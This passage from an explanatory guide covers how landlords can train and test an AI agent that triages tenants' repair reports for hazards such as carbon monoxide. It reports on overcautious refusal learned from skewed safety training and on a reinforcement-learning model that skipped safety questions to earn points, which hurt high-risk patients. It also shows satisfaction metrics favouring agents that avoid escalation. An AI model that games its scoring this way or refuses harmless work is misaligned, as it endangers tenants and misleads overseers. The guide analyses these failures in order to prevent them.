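A prompt can also include worked examples, a method called few-shot prompting. In May 2026, Zhou and Li compared this method with supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples instead of written instructions. The classifiers included logistic regression, which weighs the words in a message, and BioBERT, a small language model trained on medical text. They tested them on 300 patient messages, 26 of which described emergencies.

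The four leading language-model set-ups had a severe under-triage rate of zero, meaning that they never placed an emergency two or more levels too low. The rate for the supervised classifiers was between 0.269 and 0.308, or seven to eight of the 26 emergencies. The published rates imply these counts:

| Set-up | Emergencies recognised | One level too low | Two or more levels too low |
|---|---|---|---|
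| Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 examples | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 12 examples | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 examples | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 12 examples | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, equal numbers of each level | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| BioBERT | 7 | 11 | 8 |

Logistic regression recognised as many emergencies as Claude Haiku 4.5, but most of its misses were severe. The language models had no severe misses. They rated each missed emergency one level too low, which in this study meant a clinician would review it within 24–48 hours. This result would be less reassuring in housing, where the same error can mean a much longer wait.

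By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11% after zero errors in 26 cases. The classifiers were also at a disadvantage because they learned from 700 uncorrected labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reviewers changed 38% of its labels for the test set. The comparison therefore suggests that a landlord with few reliable labels should start with a good prompt. It doesn't show that a classifier trained on well-reviewed labels would do worse.

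More examples didn't always help. Llama 3.1-8B scored lower overall with four examples than with none, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better with four than with 12. Zhou and Li chose clear cases as examples, which may explain why the models stayed weak on the level just below emergency. A landlord should include some borderline reports among the examples, such as mould near a healthy child.

### Making a miss count for more during training

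If the landlord does train a model, it can make errors on emergencies count for more. During training, software calculates a loss for each example, which is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. It then adjusts the model to reduce the total. A class-weighted loss multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its correct level:

Loss = −weight × ln(probability given to the correct level)

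Suppose the model gives a probability of only 0.2 to the correct level for two reports, and emergencies have a weight of 10.

| Report | Correct level | Ordinary loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing boiler, family with headaches | Emergency | 1.61 | 10 | 16.1 |
| Dripping tap | Out of scope | 1.61 | 1 | 1.61 |

With the weights, correcting the boiler report reduces the total loss ten times as much as correcting the other mistake, rather than by the same amount. The weights also help because emergencies are rare. A model trained on 45 harmless reports for every emergency can otherwise reach a low total loss while missing emergencies.

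A weighted loss needs labelled reports at every level, and mislabelled reports do more damage than they would with an unweighted loss. If a call handler coded the boiler report as routine, that report gets the low weight and still trains the model not to escalate similar ones. If the landlord has only two carbon monoxide reports, giving them a very large weight may make the model memorise them.

The penalty can also depend on how far wrong the answer is. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, multiplied the number of levels between the predicted and correct urgency by a larger figure when the prediction was too low. They trained and tested the model on records of 418,100 emergency department visits, with these results:

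| Penalty for under-triage compared with over-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 times | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 times | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 times | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Doubling the penalty removed more under-triage than it added over-triage. Raising it from three to five times added about two points of over-triage for each point of under-triage removed. That may still be worthwhile if a false alarm requires only one phone call. A second hospital dataset showed a similar pattern.

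### Moving the threshold

A landlord can also lower the probability at which the agent escalates, without changing the model. The formula given earlier sets that threshold from the costs of the two errors, but it needs accurate probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, though the models ranked cases well. Given one emergency and one non-emergency from the main set of cases, the models shown gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time.

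A landlord can choose a threshold by experiment as long as the model ranks reports well. The landlord collects the model's probabilities for a set of expert-reviewed reports, tries different cut-offs, and keeps the one that causes the least total harm from misses and false alarms. The set has to include varied emergencies. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis by Yamin and colleagues involved only two illnesses, so a threshold chosen from them might not suit a third illness.

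Combining a threshold with a weighted loss can count the same harm twice. Weighting emergencies by 10 makes a well-fitted model overstate the odds of an emergency by about ten times. If the landlord wants to escalate at a true probability of 0.5%, the matching threshold for that model is about 4.8%. Keeping the threshold at 0.5% would escalate reports at a true probability of about 0.05%.

Staff may not be able to spot the model's worst misses from its reported confidence. In *ELICITED*, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient, but some other models didn't. A specially trained confidence score may work better. When Qiang and colleagues used one to pass the 20% of patients with the lowest scores to staff, under-triage among the rest was 4.7%, compared with 9.6% for all patients.

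### Fine-tuning on matched pairs

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples are mostly emergencies, the model may learn the wrong cue. Research on chatbots that refuse harmful requests has found this repeatedly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that models learn to react to harmless wording that happens to appear in the harmful examples, then refuse harmless requests that contain it. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training enabled two models to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked similar.

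A repairs agent could become overcautious in the same way. If every carbon monoxide example mentions a boiler, the agent may learn to escalate any report that mentions one, even if the only fault is a timer that is an hour slow. Matched pairs reduce this risk because the two reports share nearly all their wording but differ in the fact that determines whether to escalate. They take more work to write than ordinary examples.

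The pairs should include both relevant and irrelevant changes. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) altered patients' social or living circumstances and found that the triage level stayed the same in 87% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 96% for a fine-tuned version. This consistency is useful if the altered detail is medically irrelevant, but a model that always gave the same answer would score 100%. A repairs agent that ignored living circumstances would miss the difference between a damp storeroom and a damp nursery.

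### Rewards and penalties

Preference training and reinforcement learning both teach a model which behaviour is better, and neither requires an example of the ideal reply. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same tenant, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. This method needs many comparisons from reviewers who know about hazards. If reviewers prefer the warmer reply, the model may learn to reassure the tenant instead of asking about headaches.

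In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same conversation several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This needs simulated tenants and a scoring rule. A natural rule subtracts one point for each false alarm and many more for each miss, but the result depends heavily on the size of the miss penalty. The table compares the scores of two useless policies with that of the agent from the earlier example, which missed 10 hazards and raised 980 false alarms in a month of 10,000 reports.

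| Points lost for each miss | The agent | Escalate nothing | Escalate everything | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1,010 | −600 | −9,800 | Escalate nothing |
| 200 | −2,980 | −40,000 | −9,800 | The agent |
| 1,000 | −10,980 | −200,000 | −9,800 | Escalate everything |

Escalating every report scores better than using this agent once the penalty for a miss exceeds 882 points. Training with a penalty that large could produce an agent that simply escalates everything. A death from carbon monoxide may well be worse than 882 wasted visits, but covering that danger with a fixed rule is safer than applying the same penalty to every missed report of mould.

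The scoring rule can also discourage questions. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on invented patients. The model earned points for the right final action and lost 0.03 for each question. After learning from careful examples, it asked an average of 2.8 questions in a task about repeat prescriptions. Reinforcement learning then cut this to 1.3 and raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

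That result comes from one training run with only seven high-risk patients in the test, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop happened because most patients were not at high risk, so skipping questions usually saved points. A repairs agent would have the same incentive to skip questions about musty bedrooms, since most of them don't have a coughing child in them.

Murphy and Saenz also tried rewarding the model for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In a task about chest and abdominal pain, this improved the average score compared with rewarding only the outcome. In a task about drug doses, too large a reward led the model to ask 4.1 questions when about three would have been best, and its overall score fell. For repairs, it would be simpler to require the fixed safety questions without penalizing the agent for asking them.

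Reinforcement learning didn't reliably correct for biased training examples. When Murphy and Saenz removed all the high-risk cases from the initial training data, the model never chose emergency treatment, so there was no correct attempt to reward. When they kept 30% of those cases, reinforcement learning raised the average high-risk score, but the share of high-risk patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts was close to ideal fell from 100% to 14%. A landlord whose records contain almost no correctly coded carbon monoxide reports should write some good examples before trying reinforcement learning.

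### How incentives can undo the training

A landlord can train an agent carefully, then lose the benefit by judging it on the wrong results. Suppose one version answers the musty-bedroom report with a condensation leaflet, while another asks five questions and transfers the tenant to staff. The first version finishes the call sooner and closes the contact without staff. The tenant may also rate it higher, because it was quick and said there was nothing to worry about.

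Choosing between versions on these measures has much the same effect as training for them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service agent for card management. Its developers compared a baseline with four later versions, using an AI judge to check for unnecessary transfers to staff and measuring customer satisfaction and the share of customers who served themselves in live use. None of these measures directly counts transfers that should have happened but didn't. That may be acceptable for a lost bank card, but choosing a repairs agent this way would steadily favour versions that kept tenants away from the emergency desk.

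Satisfaction scores can also make escalation look worse than it is. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When software passed a chat to a person after detecting frustration, customers' ratings were 0.928 points lower than in chats that people had handled throughout. Ratings were higher when staff stepped in before the software prompted them. The customers the software transferred were already unhappy, so their low ratings don't show that the transfer was a mistake. A manager who saw only the average for escalated chats could still conclude that the agent should escalate less.

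Experts can check parts of an agent's work that customers can't. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts found at least one error in 9.3% of interactions with a support agent trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 25.9% for the control. They assessed critical errors separately and found them in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. A landlord would need to count critical errors as a share of real emergencies instead of all conversation segments.

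Supplier contracts need the same care. If a landlord pays a bonus for contacts the agent closes without staff, the landlord should exclude any report with a possible hazard and withhold the bonus if audits find too many missed hazards. The bonus could still reward quick handling of dripping taps, as long as the agent has completed the danger check.

### Retesting after every change

A change that seems minor can alter which reports the agent escalates. Yamin and colleagues found that models' default balance between misses and false alarms varied with both the model and the amount of reasoning. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, changing only the answer format changed how many emergencies the same models missed. The landlord should therefore retest the agent after a change to its model, prompt, reasoning setting, threshold or list of fault codes.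 The landlord's contract should stop the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

The old and new versions should be tested on the same cases. If the new version catches four emergencies that the old one missed but misses three that the old one caught, the total improves by one but doesn't show the three new failures. Someone should read the three conversations it newly missed before release. If the new version misses a clear danger such as gas or live wiring, the landlord should keep using the old one until the supplier has fixed the problem.

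Further training doesn't always make a model safer. In one of Murphy and Saenz's experiments, the version saved after 40 training steps handled each of the two high-risk test cases well at least once in 12 attempts. The version saved after 60 steps did so for only one of them. Murphy and Saenz also used the test cases to pick the best version, which made it look better than it probably was. A supplier should choose between saved versions on one set of cases, and the landlord should then test the chosen version on its own hidden set.

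A change in the law can make accurate labels wrong. A loose stair rail that was correctly labeled out of scope in October 2026 could be a significant hazard in December, after Phase 2 began. A landlord that stored the facts about the rail and the household along with the label can quickly find the affected cases and relabel them. Otherwise, someone has to review the case again.

Fixed rules and prompts are easier to update than a fine-tuned model, which may keep applying the old categories until someone retrains it. Phase 3 is planned for 2027, so most landlords have good reason to start with rules and prompts. Before Phase 3 takes effect, they should add test cases for the new hazards and rerun the old ones, because an instruction added for one hazard can change how the agent treats another.
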